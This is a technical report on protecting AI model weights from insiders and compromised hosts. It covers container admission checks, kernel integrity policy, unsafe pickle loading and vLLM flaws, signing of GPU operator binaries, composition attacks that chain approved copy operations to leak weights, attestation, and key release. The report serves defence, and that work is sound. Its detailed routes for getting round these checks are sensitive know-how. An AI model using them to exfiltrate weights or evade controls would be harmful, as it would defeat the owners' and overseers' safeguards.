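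By default, the controller rejects images that no policy covers, but it only checks namespaces (named divisions of a cluster) whose administrators have opted in. An insider who can create a namespace could therefore run unsigned images there. The company can instead set the controller to check every namespace except those the company lists. A policy can also accept unsigned images, an option Sigstore intends for helper containers that come without signatures.

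An image name such as `chat-server:latest` can later refer to a different image. The Sigstore and Kyverno admission controllers resolve the name to a hash, so the machine runs the image that passed the check.

A signature on an image doesn't cover the flags it's run with, so the insider's job with the extra logging flag would pass an image-only check. Sigstore's controller can read the rest of the job's specification, but the company has to write a rule for that.

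Two more steps bring a Kubernetes cluster closer to Google's arrangement. Spradlin and colleagues advise configuring worker machines to accept requests only from the control plane, since an attacker who can reach a worker directly bypasses the admission controller. The company also has to restrict who can request credentials for the serving program's account, because the admission controller does not issue them and a person with the right permission could obtain them without starting an approved job. Google Cloud has a service that re-checks running containers and logs those that violate an updated policy or started under an override.

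### Protecting the host after the job has started

An admission check examines what a job will start with, but an attacker on the host could later replace a file, load a modified driver or make the serving program execute something new. Spradlin and colleagues' chapter does not cover changes after deployment, which the host's operating system has to deal with.

Linux can protect a whole disk volume with dm-verity, which uses a hash tree like the one in a transparency log, with the disk's blocks as its entries. The kernel checks each block it reads against a root hash that the company has signed, and the read fails if they don't match. A related feature, fs-verity, does the same for single files.

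A verified disk does not stop someone from copying a new program to another disk and running it there. The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* describes a control that can allow programs to run only if they come from a verified volume or have a listed hash. If the policy refuses programs by default, this is allow-by-exception on the host. IPE also covers kernel modules, which are code that the operating system loads into its own core. The accelerator's driver is usually a kernel module, so the policy can block a modified driver.

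The kernel accepts only policies signed with a trusted key, so an administrator cannot install just any policy that allows everything. An update must also have a higher version number than the policy it replaces. But an administrator with enough rights can switch IPE into a mode that only logs violations, either through a startup option or while the machine is running. Signing the startup options together with the kernel prevents the switch at startup. Microsoft does this in Azure Linux with OS Guard, a hardened system for servers that run containers. To guard against a switch on a running machine, a company can withhold the necessary right from ordinary administrators and raise an alarm when the kernel logs a change of mode.

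IPE works best on machines with a fixed purpose, where the owner builds all the software. A server that only runs one model comes close to this. IPE is less well suited to a research machine where people install new packages every day, partly because most Linux distributions sign packages but not the individual programs inside them. IPE also doesn't protect against flaws in the kernel.

Commercial products have been slow to enforce rules about which programs may run. In the preview version of OS Guard, IPE only logs violations. Azure Container Linux, which replaces OS Guard, is generally available and supports machines with NVIDIA GPUs. It verifies the operating system's files at startup and while the system runs, but it does not yet restrict which programs may run. Microsoft plans to add IPE in a later release.

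### Python and shell access

Much of the software that serves models is written in Python, which creates a gap in these controls. When a server runs `python serve.py`, the kernel checks the Python interpreter, which reads and runs other programs. The kernel treats `serve.py` as a text file, so an insider could give the approved interpreter a different file.

Linux now lets an interpreter have the kernel check a script as it would check a compiled program. *Executability check*, in the Linux kernel documentation, also describes two settings, one that blocks scripts that fail the check and one that blocks commands typed or passed in as text. A server with valuable weights should have both. In a researcher's session, a company might block only unapproved scripts so that the researcher can still type commands. The interpreter has to request the check, so the company needs a version of Python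 that does. Even then, the kernel cannot verify code that a program generates in memory while running, and it treats operator binaries sent to the accelerator as data.

Shell access, the ability to log in and type commands, lets an administrator use approved tools for unapproved purposes. For example, a debugger signed by the operating system's vendor can read another program's memory. If that program is serving a model, its memory may hold prompts, answers and the job's credential. A company can leave debuggers and shells out of the server's disk image, block remote logins, and replace a faulty machine's software with a fresh copy instead of repairing it by hand. Any emergency login that is still necessary should require a second person's approval, like an override of the admission check.

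### Model files that contain programs

An approved program can also run code that it loads as data. Python's standard format for saving objects, pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding them, and those instructions can call other functions. Loading a pickle file therefore runs whatever instructions its author put in it. Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that PyTorch's .pth files can use pickle, and that TensorFlow's SavedModel format can also contain arbitrary code. They report that in 2023 and early 2024 people downloaded several freely shared models that contained malicious code, some of it able to steal data or install back doors.

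The danger extends to the company's own models as well as models from strangers. An insider who can write to its weight store could replace a pickle file with one that contains a program. The approved serving program would then run that program with the job's credential, after every admission check had passed.

Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend SafeTensors, a format that stores the numbers with a short description of their names, types and shapes. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has no instructions to execute, which solves the problem of code inside the weights file. Signing is still needed to show that the numbers are the right ones, and the format has no effect on code that arrives beside the weights.

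New model designs often need new Python code, so a Hugging Face repository can include that code and a configuration file entry that points the loader to it. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, has an option called `trust_remote_code` that is supposed to control whether such code runs. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010*, a record in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes versions that ran the code during startup even with the option off. An admission policy would have accepted the job, because the option was correctly off in the reviewed settings file. Storing the weights in SafeTensors format would not have stopped the code from running either.

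OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) describes a similar flaw in vLLM's handling of one model's configuration, where the same function fetched and ran Python from a repository. Because two parts of vLLM had this flaw, a company should not rely on the option alone. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-22807* recommends running vLLM with few privileges, no outbound network connection and read-only model storage, and reviewing model configurations for custom code. A company can also have two people review any Python in a model repository, as they would its own source code, and then pin the repository to the reviewed version by hash.

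Plug-ins, extra packages that a serving program loads to add features, raise the same difficulty. If they are part of the container image, review and provenance cover them. If the program loads them from a shared folder or a location set in an environment variable, an insider could add code without changing the image or any flag. The admission policy should therefore treat environment variables and attached folders as configuration that needs approval.

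### Flaws in serving software

Large models often run on several servers, whose processes send one another data structures. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-566* (2026) describes a message queue in vLLM 0.6.2 that passed whatever it received directly to pickle, so anyone who could reach the queue could run code on the server. The design assumed that only trusted processes could send messages.

vLLM's maintainers dispute the seriousness of a similar report about version 0.6.0. In a note in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53637* (2026), they say that vLLM does not use the code in the way the report describes, and that the problem exists only if somebody exposes internal interfaces to a network. The entry nevertheless has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The maintainers may be right about normal installations, but then the server's safety depends on network settings, which a signature on the image does not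 cover. Cybersecurity Help's *Deserialization of untrusted data in vLLM multi-node cluster configuration* (2026) rates another flaw of this type as medium and lists a patch.

Authentication between servers would keep outsiders away from such interfaces. Google says its internal protocol gives each service the verified identity of whoever is connecting. But if the servers exchange pickled objects, an attacker who takes over one can still run code on the others. A message format that holds only data removes this danger.

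Some flaws let anyone who can send a request attack the server. vLLM, a tool for serving models, unsafely rebuilt data structures from input to its programming interface, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) warns that any user with access could crash the server and perhaps run code on it. Averlon's *CVE-2026-22778* describes a flaw in vLLM's handling of invalid images that an attacker could combine with a fault in an image decoder to run code. BentoML, another tool for serving models, had a deserialisation flaw that didn't require a login, according to vuln.today.

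| Component | Flaw | Affected versions | Fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, model loader | Ran custom model code with the option off | 0.10.1 to 0.13.0 | 0.14.0 | OSV |
| vLLM, programming interface | Unsafe deserialisation of users' input | 0.10.2 to 0.11.0 | 0.11.1 | OSV |
| vLLM, image input | Memory leak usable in an attack on the decoder | From 0.8.3 until the fix | 0.14.1 | Averlon |
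| BentoML | Unsafe deserialisation without a login | 1.4.2 and earlier | A release after 1.4.2 | vuln.today |

These examples come from two projects and are not a complete list. In each case the admission check would have accepted the vulnerable server, because the company meant to run that software. Companies can limit the damage from such flaws by decoding images in a separate process that has no access to the weights or the job's credential.

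Admission checks help get fixes installed. Spradlin and colleagues suggest requiring a recent scan for known vulnerabilities, and a company can also set a minimum version for each component. These rules need regular updates. For example, a company that set its minimum vLLM version at 0.14.0 to exclude the model loader flaw would still have admitted servers with the image flaw until it raised the minimum to 0.14.1.

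## Checking the programs that run on the accelerator itself

An admission check can keep an unapproved serving program from starting, but the accelerator isn't involved in that check. The approved program later sends the attention operator to the accelerator, and the host's kernel treats the operator's file as data. An attacker who takes over that program, or the driver beneath it, could send a different operator even after every earlier check had passed.

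### How an operator binary reaches the chip

When the serving program first needs the attention operator, the driver copies the operator's native instructions into the GPU's memory, either taking them from a matching cubin or compiling them from PTX.

To run code on a GPU, a program on the host adds a launch request to a queue that the GPU reads. The request names the function to run, its arguments and the number of threads, or parallel copies (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, *Honeycomb*, 2023). Huawei's Ascend accelerators work similarly. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) explains that each request, called a task, holds the starting address of the operator binary and the addresses of its data. A scheduler on the chip works through the queue in order. Software on the host fills the queue, so the host decides which binary runs, on which data and in what order.

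NVIDIA's GPUs check signatures early on this path but apparently not at the end. The table covers the Hopper and Blackwell generations and is based on *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

| Step | Software involved | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU starts | Firmware | The GPU runs only NVIDIA-signed firmware |
| The operating system starts | Driver | The host's operating system checks the driver's signature |
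| The program loads an operator | Operator binary | None described |
| The program launches the operator | Launch request | None described |

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced the firmware check on an H100 (Hopper) GPU by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip. The driver on the host delivers the firmware, and a small security processor on the GPU verifies NVIDIA's signatures before launching it. A hostile host could withhold the firmware but could not substitute its own. By contrast, the host both delivers an operator binary and decides to run it.

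NVIDIA also offers a confidential computing mode, which connects the GPU to a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that covers a whole virtual machine on the host's CPU. The virtual machine checks the driver's signature again, and encryption protects all traffic between it and the GPU. If somebody alters the attention operator on the way, the GPU detects the change and rejects the message. A message counter also stops an attacker from replaying valid traffic. These protections show that the binary came from the virtual machine, but not that anybody approved it.

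NVIDIA has a commercial reason not to require signatures on operator binaries. Nertney and Mandakolathur present it as an advantage that customers' existing programs run without changes once the GPU has proved its identity. If NVIDIA required signatures, every customer would have to register a key and sign its operators before running them.

A company that uses accelerators from Google, AMD or Amazon has to ask the maker the same question, since each writes its own firmware and driver. It should ask specifically about operator binaries, because a vendor can truthfully advertise "signed code" when only the firmware is signed.

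### What the SL5 draft asks for

NIST's original control SI-7(15) requires an organisation to authenticate selected software before installing it. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues applies the control to all code that runs on accelerators in weight enclaves, including operator binaries, and requires the accelerator itself to check the code just before running it. A chip that met this requirement would refuse to run an unsigned attention operator even if an attacker controlled the whole host.

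Accelerators must also verify their startup process with a mechanism built into the hardware, and accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. The draft treats firmware as essential because it implements the other protections, so an attacker who could change it could turn them off.

NVIDIA's chips come close to meeting the firmware requirement, but Thiergart and colleagues find that they fall short of the others. They note that Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on a CPU TEE, so the GPU relies on the host's processor to keep out unauthorised software. NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the mode's scope, while the draft assumes some attackers will open the hardware.

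A chip that checks operators needs the right key as well as the right firmware. The chip can verify firmware with the manufacturer's key, but only the company running the model knows which operators it has approved. The chip would therefore have to store the company's public key where the host cannot overwrite it. Otherwise an attacker could install their own key and sign their own operators.

New hardware security features take years to develop, so the draft advises companies to approach chip makers during chip design. It leaves open whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time. Companies that cannot wait can run the check on the host.

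### A signed loader on the host

A company can run a small loader program inside a confidential virtual machine and let only that program send code to the GPU. The loader holds the company's public key and checks that each GPU program has a valid signature and meets the minimum version before passing it to the driver. The host's administrator cannot alter the loader, and a remote party can confirm that the right loader is running.

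This design works with hardware already on sale, but the company must trust a lot of software. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU, and can fully configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can therefore undermine the GPU's protection. Researchers have published a series of flaws in both AMD's and Intel's technology for such machines.

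The serving program may be an attacker's easiest way in. If vLLM runs in the same virtual machine as the loader and has one of the flaws described earlier, an attacker may be able to get into that machine by sending a malicious request. The operating system must then stop the serving program from reaching the driver directly, even if the attacker has gained administrator rights.

NVIDIA reports that inference on Blackwell GPUs runs at up to 98% of its normal speed with confidential computing on. This is a vendor's best case, and workloads that move more data between the host and the GPU may do worse. Checking signatures should add very little overhead, because the loader checks each operator once.

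Large models make the arrangement harder to build. A 1 TB model needs at least 13 H100 GPUs with 80 GB each, but Nertney and Mandakolathur describe at most eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. The company would need at least two such machines that check each other before exchanging data. Hopper's eight-GPU mode also leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts it. On the newer Vera Rubin system, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. That domain would hold a much larger model, but the company would still have to trust the CPUs inside it.

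### A check by the chip's firmware

The same signature check could run in the accelerator's firmware, so it would no longer depend on trusting the CPU, the operating system or the driver. The firmware would copy the operator into memory that the host cannot write to, verify the signature there, and launch only verified copies. It has to copy the operator before verifying it, because otherwise the host could swap the file between the two steps.

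The check would probably take little time. Dhar and colleagues measured a peak of 6.1 GB per second for decrypting and authenticating data on the general-purpose processors inside a Huawei accelerator. At that speed, checking 100 MB of operator binaries would take about 16 milliseconds and would happen only once, when the model loads. However, only the chip maker can add the check, because the chip rejects firmware from anyone else.

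### Approved operations in a harmful order

Even a chip that verified every signature could leak the weights. Suppose the company has signed two copy operations. One moves weights into a working buffer, where the next layer of the model needs them. The other moves a working buffer into the output area, so that the host can collect the model's answer. The model needs both, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with either. A hostile host that runs them one after the other on the same buffer gets the weights:

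weights → working buffer → output area

This is a composition attack. The attacker controls only the order of the queue and the addresses that the operations work on, so the attack needs no forged signature and no flaw in either operation. The host can sometimes get the same result from a single copy operation by giving it the address of the weights instead of the address of the answer.

The SL5 draft therefore requires more than signatures under SI-7(15). Companies must also ensure that a compromised host cannot misuse approved workloads to extract secrets. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. The chip's firmware can enforce an approved sequence of operations, or the company can combine many operations into a few large ones that leave the host little to rearrange.

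### Checking the sequence of tasks

Ascend-CC implements the sequence check on Huawei's Ascend 910A. Most of its creators work for Huawei, so they could change the firmware. It assumes that the model owner, the customer who sends data and the cloud provider do not trust one another, and that the cloud provider controls the host. The model owner shares a secret key, K_M, with the accelerator, and the customer shares another, K_D. Each uses their key to compute message authentication codes (MACs).

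Take a model with three operator binaries, B₁ to copy data in, B₂ to multiply and B₃ to copy the result out. The model owner encrypts the weights and binaries and computes a code for the binaries in their proper order:

S = MAC(K_M; B₁, B₂, B₃)

The host loads the encrypted model and chooses where each binary goes, say at addresses 10, 20 and 30. It reports the addresses to the customer, who already has S and returns two codes:

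P₁ = MAC(K_D; 10, 20, 30)

P₂ = MAC(K_D; S)

When the host asks the accelerator to run the model, the firmware first cuts off the host's access to the model, the data and the task queue. It then reads the addresses in the queue and checks them against P₁. Next it decrypts the binaries at those addresses, computes its own version of S in the order it found them, and checks the result against P₂. It decrypts the weights only if both checks pass.

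Suppose the host tries to run B₃ before B₂. If it reorders the queue after the customer has replied, the addresses are in the order 10, 30, 20 and P₁ does not match. If it instead sends the customer the addresses in the wrong order, the customer cannot tell and P₁ matches, but the firmware then finds the binaries in the order B₁, B₃, B₂, computes a different S, and stops at P₂. The customer cannot help the host forge S, because only the model owner and the accelerator know K_M.

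The codes, as Dhar and colleagues describe them, cover where each binary starts but not the addresses of the data it works on. A host could therefore leave the sequence unchanged but give the final copy operation a different source. Other rules limit the damage, since the host can copy out only the model's output, and only after the firmware has encrypted it with the customer's key. That may not be enough against an attacker who controls both the host and a customer account, because they could decrypt the output. A stricter version would include the data addresses in the approved sequence.

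Ascend-CC slows inference by a smaller percentage when the model takes longer to answer. For Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, it generally added less than 0.1% to inference time. For GPT-Neo, which has only 125 million parameters, it added about 16% with an input of 50 tokens and 0.91% with about 2,000. The percentage is higher for shorter computations because encryption adds a fixed amount of time. Loading GPT-Neo took 50 to 71% longer, from a baseline of a quarter of a second.

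These results are encouraging but narrow. Dhar and colleagues measured only inference, with one request at a time. Their largest model ran out of memory on inputs longer than about 2,000 tokens, so the figures are a poor guide to the performance of a model that spans hundreds of accelerators and has to encrypt the traffic between them. The researchers expect training to work without changes by the programmer but report no measurements of it.

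### Fewer and larger operators

A fused operator combines several operations into one compiled program. In the copy example, one could take an encrypted prompt, run the whole model and write out only an encrypted answer. The weights would still pass through a working buffer, but the host would have no separate copy operation to point at that buffer.

Fusing operators makes the remaining combinations easier to analyse. With 200 separate operators, a host can run 40,000 ordered pairs and 8 million sequences of three, compared with 25 pairs and 125 sequences of three for five fused operators. Since a host can also build longer sequences, the analyst should look for a property that holds for any sequence, such as that no operator ever writes weights or prompts in readable form to a place that another operator copies data out of.

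Thiergart and colleagues see an advantage in not needing the chip maker's help, though the software becomes more complicated. That advantage is only partial, because fused operators protect nothing if the host can load an unapproved operator beside them. The company still needs a signature check somewhere, and on today's GPUs that means a loader in a CPU TEE. Each change also requires more review. Replacing the scaling calculation with 0.125, for example, would alter a fused program that contains the entire model, so the company would have to repeat its leakage analysis on all of it.

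### Analysing the binary

Honeycomb checks what an operator can do rather than who signed it. Before an operator runs, a program called the validator decodes its native instructions and works out which memory addresses it can reach. Analyzing code this way, without running it, is called static validation.

Accelerator programs suit this kind of analysis because their memory accesses tend to follow regular patterns. Suppose an operator runs 16 blocks of 64 threads, and each thread writes one four-byte number. If g is the block number, from 0 to 15, and t the thread number within the block, from 0 to 63, each thread writes to

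address = start + 4 × (64g + t)

The largest offset is 4 × (64 × 15 + 63) = 4,092, and the last number ends at byte 4,096. The validator can therefore prove that the operator never writes outside a 4,096-byte buffer. The proof would no longer hold if the host launched the operator with 17 blocks, so Honeycomb also controls the launch settings. Where the validator cannot prove that an access is safe, the developer can add a runtime check. Inference with the language model BERT needed no such checks.

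A major advantage is that the company doesn't have to trust the compiler. Mai and colleagues note that the compiler tools and the driver for their test GPU, an AMD RX 6900 XT, each contain about two million lines of code. Honeycomb excludes both from the trusted software, along with the operating system. It relies on a CPU TEE, the validator, and two monitors that control communication with the GPU. The prototype slowed BERT and NanoGPT, a small program for training language models, by about 2%.

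This kind of static validation establishes where an operator reads and writes, but not whether its arithmetic is right. The operator with the constant 0.125 would pass, and so would one that a saboteur designed to give slightly wrong answers. Validation works best alongside a signature, which ties the operator to a reviewed source. It could also supply part of the proof that fused operators need.

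| Design | What the company must trust | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed loader in a CPU TEE | CPU and GPU, the virtual machine's operating system, the driver and the loader | Up to 98% of normal inference speed, according to NVIDIA | Hardware on sale, but the company must secure the loader |
| Signature check in the chip's firmware | The accelerator and its firmware | Probably small, at loading | Needs the chip maker |
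| Sequence check in firmware (Ascend-CC) | The accelerator and its firmware | Under 0.1% for most Llama tests, up to 16% for a tiny model | Research prototype for inference |
| Static validation (Honeycomb) | CPU TEE, GPU, validator and two monitors | About 2% for two language model workloads | Research prototype on one AMD GPU |

The signed loader is the practical choice for a company that has to act now. It protects well against a curious or bribed host administrator, but poorly against someone who breaks into the virtual machine. A company preparing for SL5 attackers should meanwhile press chip makers for the sequence check, the only one of the four that both removes the need to trust the host and addresses composition attacks.

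### Four kinds of work in the enclave

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether sequence checks and fused operators are feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability. These workloads differ in how predictable their operations are and in what must leave the chip.

Inference suits both remedies best. A model makes one pass over the prompt and then one for each new token, so a 500-token answer repeats almost the same sequence about 500 times. The sequence can vary with prompt length, the number of users served together and which attention implementation PyTorch chooses. If the company rounds its workloads to 8 group sizes and 10 lengths, it has 80 sequences to approve, which software can generate and sign.

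The software also has to know the sequence of operations in advance. Dhar and colleagues describe two ways PyTorch can drive an accelerator. In eager mode, each operation runs as soon as it arrives, so the firmware has no complete list to check. In graph mode, PyTorch compiles the whole computation first. A company could serve its model in graph mode and lose little, but developers often prefer eager mode because they can inspect results as they go.

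A large training run repeats its steps for weeks, so approving the sequence takes little effort compared with the run. But training must regularly save checkpoints, copies of the weights from which the run can resume after a failure. An approved training sequence therefore includes an operation that sends the weights off the chip, which is the goal of a composition attack, so the firmware has to encrypt each checkpoint with a key that the host does not have. Accelerators also exchange intermediate results throughout the run, and the SL5 draft requires them to encrypt that traffic in hardware.

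Fine-tuning uses the same operations in many shorter runs, each with its own data and settings. The company could approve a template that lets engineers choose the number of steps and the layers to update, and the firmware would check that each run fits the template. If every combination of layers needed its own fused operator, the company would spend much of its time compiling and analysing operators.

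Interpretability is the hardest case. The researcher who tried thirty versions of her program in an afternoon might change the sequence every time. A general recording tool that lets her store the activations after any combination of a model's 100 layers allows 2¹⁰⁰ choices, more than 10³⁰, so no list could hold all the sequences. The tool could instead record every layer in a fixed sequence and discard what she does not need, which is practical for short texts at the 2 MB per token calculated earlier. This would not help her when she wants to alter the activations and see how the model's behavior changes.

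Compilers often fuse operations to avoid writing intermediate results to memory, which is another problem for her because she wants to read those results. She would need a separate version of the model that keeps them, and somebody would have to show that this version does not leak the weights.

Performance engineers also lose some of their tools. NVIDIA turns off the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. It offers a development mode that keeps them on. Ascend-CC blocks all debugging commands. Engineers can tune the attention operator on machines without protected weights, using dummy numbers of the same size, and then move it into the enclave.

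### Code compiled at run time

All of these designs are simpler if the final instructions exist before the server starts, but often they don't, and the build service then cannot sign them. The driver can compile PTX after the server starts, and NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute* page lists a library, introduced with version 12.4 of the CUDA toolkit, that lets programs create fatbins while running.

One approach is to sign the compiler and trust its output. The server runs an approved compiler inside the TEE with fixed options and gives it only signed source or PTX. This lets the server build a fast operator for any new input shape within seconds. But the company runs instructions that nobody has tested, so a compiler fault like the one that affected Claude on TPUs would go straight into service. If the accelerator runs only signed code, the compiler also needs a signing key on every server,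 which gives thieves many more places to steal one. A key that expires within minutes and can sign only operators would limit the harm from a theft.

The alternative is for the build service to compile, test and sign every binary that the servers will need. An attention operator with 3 implementations, compiled for 4 generations of GPU and 20 input shapes, would need 240 binaries, and 50 such operators would need 12,000. Producing these by hand would be tedious, but the build service automates it. When a request arrives with an unanticipated shape, the server can use a slower general version while the build service prepares a fast one.

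Signing each compiler output fits the SL5 draft better, because the draft requires testing as well as signing before code enters a weight enclave. It also makes driver upgrades less risky, since the signed native instructions don't change when the driver's compiler does. Signing the compiler may be good enough for research on unprotected models, where new shapes and operators appear all day. Static validation is a compromise. A server could compile an operator, prove that its memory accesses are safe and then run it without trusting the compiler, but this wouldn't catch incorrect arithmetic.

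### Changes after loading

Even if the attention operator has a valid signature and is in its proper place in the sequence, a faulty program may be able to overwrite its instructions in the GPU's memory once the operator has begun to run.

On ordinary computers, operating systems usually mark each area of memory as either writable or executable, never both, so that a program's instructions can't be overwritten while it runs. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026), which concerns memory errors in machine learning software, cites earlier research showing that GPUs do not support this rule. An operator that writes past the end of its buffer can therefore overwrite another operator's instructions and change what that operator does. An overflow in a thread's private memory can also overwrite a return address, the location where the program continues after finishing a function. The program may then jump to instructions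 that its author never meant to run at that point.

This research shows that an attacker can use a memory error to alter a GPU program after loading, but not that anyone has done so against a commercial AI service. Gu and colleagues add that published code injection attacks on GPUs typically assume the attacker already shares the victim's protected environment. The danger is therefore greatest after an attacker breaks into the virtual machine, or when an operator with a memory error processes user-controlled data.

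Designs that check code at loading mostly miss such changes. Ascend-CC locks the host out of the accelerator's memory, but the stray write comes from an operator on the chip. Static validation does better because it can reject an operator that might write outside its own data. NVIDIA's hardware already prevents any change to firmware between loading and the next reset, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Companies could ask chip makers to extend the same protection to operator binaries.

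Until then, developers can look for the errors before attackers do. *CuSafe* detects memory corruption on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs by attaching information about each buffer's limits to the addresses programs use. Across 44 programs, including two Llama models, it slowed execution by 13% on average and used 0.3% more memory. Making up for a 13% slowdown in a fleet of 10,000 accelerators would take about 1,300 more chips. Most companies would probably run such a tool during testing, and keep it on in production only for operators that handle unusual input such as images.

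Other researchers try to catch an altered program while it runs. *ShadowScope* (2025) compares indirect signals from a running operator with a trusted reference, and detected four types of attack at rates of up to 100%. With extra hardware that current chips lack, it reduced performance by 4.6%. False alarms could make such a monitor hard to use. If a server launches 1,000 operators a second and the monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, it raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. *WarpGuard* proposes restricting NVIDIA's native code to the jumps that the program is supposed to make, which would block a jump to an overwritten return address even if the overflow itself went unnoticed.

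A company can also check the instructions again after loading. *SAGE* (2023) does this on NVIDIA's A100 using only software, and is designed to work even when malicious code is running on both the GPU and the CPU. It needs no secret stored in the chip, so an attacker has none to extract. If such a check ran every minute, an altered attention operator could do harm for at most a minute. The SL5 draft also calls for continuous verification, with a log that reveals tampering, because a statement made when the model loaded does not cover later changes to its code.

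## Remote proof of what is running, and keys released on that proof

The checks described so far run on the company's own machines. A customer who sends a prompt has no access to those machines, and the model's owner may have rented them from a cloud provider. Both need evidence that they can check remotely and trust even if the server's administrator is dishonest. Attestation can provide it if the hardware has recorded which software has loaded since the server started.

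### Measured boot

A server starts in stages. Firmware runs first and loads the operating system, which then starts the serving program. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control and sends the hash to a register, a small store in protected hardware. On many servers this is a separate security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM). Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register. It can only submit a new measurement m, and the hardware then computes

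new value = H(old value ‖ m)

where ‖ means joining the two strings end to end. The register goes back to its starting value only when the machine restarts.

The toy function H(r ‖ m) = (7r + m) mod 101 can stand in for the hash. Suppose the register starts at 0, and the firmware, operating system and serving program have measurements of 12, 45 and 30.

1. Firmware: (7 × 0 + 12) mod 101 = 12
2. Operating system: (7 × 12 + 45) mod 101 = 28
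3. Serving program: (7 × 28 + 30) mod 101 = 24

If somebody alters the operating system so that its measurement is 46, the register goes from 12 to 29 and ends at 31. Loading the same three pieces in a different order also changes the result. For example, the register ends at 35 if the operating system loads last.

The altered operating system can't keep its measurement out of the register, because the measurement was recorded before the system started running. It could try to restore the expected value by submitting further measurements. With the toy function this is easy, since a measurement of 23 takes the register from 29 to 24. With a real hash function such as SHA-384, nobody knows how to find such a measurement. The scheme depends on the first piece of code, which nothing measures beforehand, so chip makers usually put it in memory that nobody can rewrite.

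Measured boot lets every program run, including unsigned firmware that the signature checks in the previous section would refuse. Whoever later reads the register decides whether to trust what ran, so a customer and a model owner can apply different rules to the same machine.

The register covers only what the stages hash. If the serving program's image includes the attention operator, replacing the scaling calculation with 0.125 changes the register's final value. The insider's `--request-log` flag changes that value only if the startup settings are also measured.

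### Checking an attestation document

An attestation document contains the register values, the version of the chip's own firmware, some data supplied by the software that asked for it, and the hardware's signature. The software-supplied data usually includes a random number from the verifier, which proves that the document is new. A verifier then works through these checks:

1. The certificates lead from the signing key to the chip maker's root certificate, and the maker has revoked none of them.
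2. The signature matches the document.
3. The random number is the one the verifier sent.
4. The chip's firmware is recent enough, and debugging is off.
5. The register values match an approved build.

The verifier must use its own copy of the root certificate, because a hostile server could supply a false root along with a forged document. It must also check that debug mode is off, because an attacker can watch or control a program running in that mode even when the hardware and code are genuine.

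The approved values come from the build pipeline. For Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, for example, the build tools pack a container into an enclave image and compute its measurements, which the company can sign and publish. An outsider can recompute them if the build is reproducible. Otherwise, a match shows that the machine runs the image the company intended, but the outsider has to trust the company about what the image contains.

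The list is easier to keep current if each layer has its own register. Suppose the company accepts 3 versions of the firmware, 2 of the operating system and 4 of the serving program. If everything goes into one register, there are 24 valid final values, and a routine firmware update adds 8 more. With separate registers, the list has 9 values and the update adds one. TPMs have several registers partly for this reason.

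### Releasing the key to the weights

The design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in June 2025 requires an attestation check before model weights can be decrypted. The weights stay encrypted in storage, and a key service releases the decryption key only to code it recognises. If a company instead read attestation documents in a weekly audit, a thief could copy the weights before the audit took place.

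Usually, a data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which never leaves the key service, encrypts the data key. The encrypted data key can then be stored next to the weights, and the key service handles only a few dozen bytes, even for a 1 TB model.

When a server needs the model, the steps are:

1. Software on the host starts the enclave (here, the TEE that holds the serving program) and copies the encrypted weights into it.
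2. The enclave generates a new key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory, and obtains an attestation document that contains the public key.
3. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the key service and sends the document with the encrypted data key.
4. The key service checks the document, decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key, and returns it.
5. The enclave recovers the data key and decrypts the weights.

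All this traffic passes through the host, which may be hostile. The host can copy the reply in step 4 but cannot decrypt it, because only the enclave has the private key. Resending an old attestation document does not help the host either, because the service would encrypt the reply to a public key for which the host never had the private key. If an insider starts a modified serving program that writes the weights to a disk, the program's measurement is not on the list, so the service refuses the request.

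The protection depends on what the approved code does with the weights afterwards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the enclave program to be a general loader that contains no secrets, so that the model owner, the provider and ideally the customers can read its source. Such a loader can serve many models and rarely needs to change, which also shortens the list of approved measurements.

The rollback attack described earlier works here too. When the company replaces release 7 of the attention operator with release 8, it has to remove the old image's measurement from the key service's policy. Otherwise, if the old image has a security hole, an insider can start that image, get the key because its measurement is still approved, exploit the hole and read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

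Key release also does not protect unencrypted copies of the weights. If training ends outside a TEE, the finished weights are in ordinary storage for a while. The company can encrypt them and destroy the readable copy, or train inside a TEE, which is much harder. Even encrypted copies are worth guarding, because a thief can keep one for years in the hope that the key leaks or the encryption fails.

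### Where the key service runs

Anyone who can edit the key service's policy can add their own program to the approved list and so, in effect, decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service.

| Place | Who could change the policy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service, in the model owner's account | Administrators of the account, anyone who takes over their access, and the provider | The provider has to be trusted |
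| A machine that the model owner controls elsewhere | The model owner's administrators, or an intruder on that machine | The owner must build a secure key service and connect it over an outside network |
| Inside the TEE | Nobody, without changing the code and so its measurement | The TEE may have no permanent storage for the key |

The cloud provider's key management service is the most convenient option, since it may already be able to check the provider's own attestation documents. But an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can find the encrypted weights in storage, look up which key protects them, and, with one edit to the key's policy, give themselves permission to decrypt the weights without using an enclave.

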